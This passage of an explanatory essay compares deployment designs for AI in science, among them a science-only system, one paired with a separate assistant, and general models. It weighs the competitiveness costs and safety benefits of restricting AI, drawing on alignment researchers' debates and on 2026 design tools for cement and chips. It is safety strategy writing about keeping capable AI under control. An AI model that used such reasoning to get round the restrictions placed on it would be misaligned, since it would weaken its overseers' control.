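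The comparison could have a different result for a medical invention. At the rate in the Chinese vaccine trial, a chatbot would lead to roughly 53,000 extra vaccinations or bookings for every million parents, which is a lot to give up. But people can write good leaflets, so some of these vaccinations might still happen under A, without an assistant.

An assistant could also make the arrangement safer in one respect. Steve Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, repeats an example in which people ask an AI for a fusion power plant but forget to ask whether the design would make nuclear weapons easier to build. A science-only AI would be unlikely to mention this risk, because misuse depends on what people do. Under A, someone on the staff has to think of it. An assistant that only read designs and listed ways to misuse them would help, and it wouldn't have to persuade anyone.

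### Whether a restricted system could compete

Society might be able to adopt A when an individual developer can't. Byrnes raised this with Garrabrant and Shah in 2021. He said that an AI that can't interact with people seemed uncompetitive and unable to solve all of alignment. He has since made a similar complaint about an AI that knows only mathematics, saying it would be a fun toy and produce plenty of proofs while some other group got closer to building a dangerous general system.

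In a comment on Arbital's behaviorist genie page, Christiano wrote that it would be shocking for people to accept so large a loss of usefulness. He thought it would happen only if all the reasonable ways of controlling less restricted AI failed, and either one very well-coordinated group took over the world or the world as a whole became very well coordinated. The critic who measured usefulness in bits similarly thought it would take either strong global coordination or a single developer far enough ahead to hold back.

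These conditions are demanding because they concern AI that would replace D everywhere. A cement producer that buys a narrow design tool and keeps its own sales staff needs the tool to find a good cement before competitors do, but it doesn't need the world to coordinate.

B resolves only half of the competitiveness objection. The restriction makes the science-only AI useless for dealing with people, which adding an assistant can fix, but it may also make the AI a worse scientist. Hubinger thought the cost of training such a system would depend on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with fields such as language, and in 2020 he left the question open. Shah expected that learning to reason from human examples would be much easier than learning without them. If he is right, a general model may be better at chemistry, in which case a producer using B would lose to one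 using D, however well B's assistant wrote letters.

Perhaps a restricted system could instead give its owners such a large lead that competition stopped mattering. In the 2021 discussion, one participant compared this to inventing nuclear weapons in 1800 and suggested that the inventor could gain influence without violence by offering the world enough of value. Shah thought such scenarios were hard to make plausible unless the inventor was already a major power. Another participant pointed out that influence wouldn't be enough, because somebody would still have to make AI safe afterwards.

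### New technology without progress on alignment

The same gap led Hubinger to worry that a science-only AI's inventions could make other advanced AI easier to build but no safer. Of the 11 proposals he compared, science-only AI is the only one in which the AI can't help align the next AI.

This worry applies to B about as much as to A, since an assistant that answers questions about cement does no alignment research either. The assistant in C could do some, and so could D. The risk units above don't account for this research, so they probably make C and D look somewhat worse than they should.

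Leaving adoption to people might slow the dangerous inventions less than the others. It would slow the cement. But suppose the science-only AI finds a way to make computer chips ten times as efficient. Chip makers and AI companies already want this, no building code would delay it, and a handful of firms could put it to use. If Yudkowsky is right that narrow AI goes where regulation is light, slow human adoption would hold back houses and medicines far more than it held back AI. Under A, the inventions that worried Hubinger could therefore come into use first.

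Developers could refuse to give the science-only AI any tasks about computing hardware, but their competitors might still assign them. Hubinger suggested concentrating on technology that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain as software). He thought it quite unclear whether this was possible or would help. He was more hopeful about money and power, since people with a large enough technological lead could invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI. They would have to choose to use their lead that way.

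### What developers were building in 2026

Most of the 2026 research described earlier, such as the agents for biologists and Agent Rosetta, looks like C, except that narrow tools take the place of the science-only AI. The general coding agents that rebuilt scientific models from published papers are closer to D, because they no longer needed anyone else to supply the tool.

Option A already exists on a small scale. The search for copper-slag cements and the BOxCrete strength predictor use no information about builders or committees, and engineers do the rest of the work. MIT's planned playbook for building designers is reasonably close to option B.

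The main obstacle to a general version of A is that developers train their best models on human text. A developer that wanted a general science-only AI would have to train a new model from scratch on different data, and might have to accept a model that is weaker at science for years.

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that it would be weird if AI could hold humanlike conversations and run companies long before it was much good at science. Ngo expected people to find cleverer ways of using narrow systems. Both were partly right about the tools of 2026, in which narrow programs do much of the technical work and a general model controls when they run.

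Yudkowsky also thought that a system trained until it could propose credible ideas about nanotechnology would probably have gone past "the point of safe shallowness". But he couldn't rule out a scientist that had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. That possibility would favor A, because a shallow enough system might never notice people, but it would be less reassuring for a general model, which has already read about them.

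As general models get better at science, C is likely to turn into D, because a producer has little reason to keep paying for a separate science-only AI once its assistant can do the chemistry. B is easier to preserve for a product like cement. A narrow optimiser can search for recipes, and a general model with no access to the optimiser can draft the paperwork for people to check. A producer could try this with the tools available in 2026.
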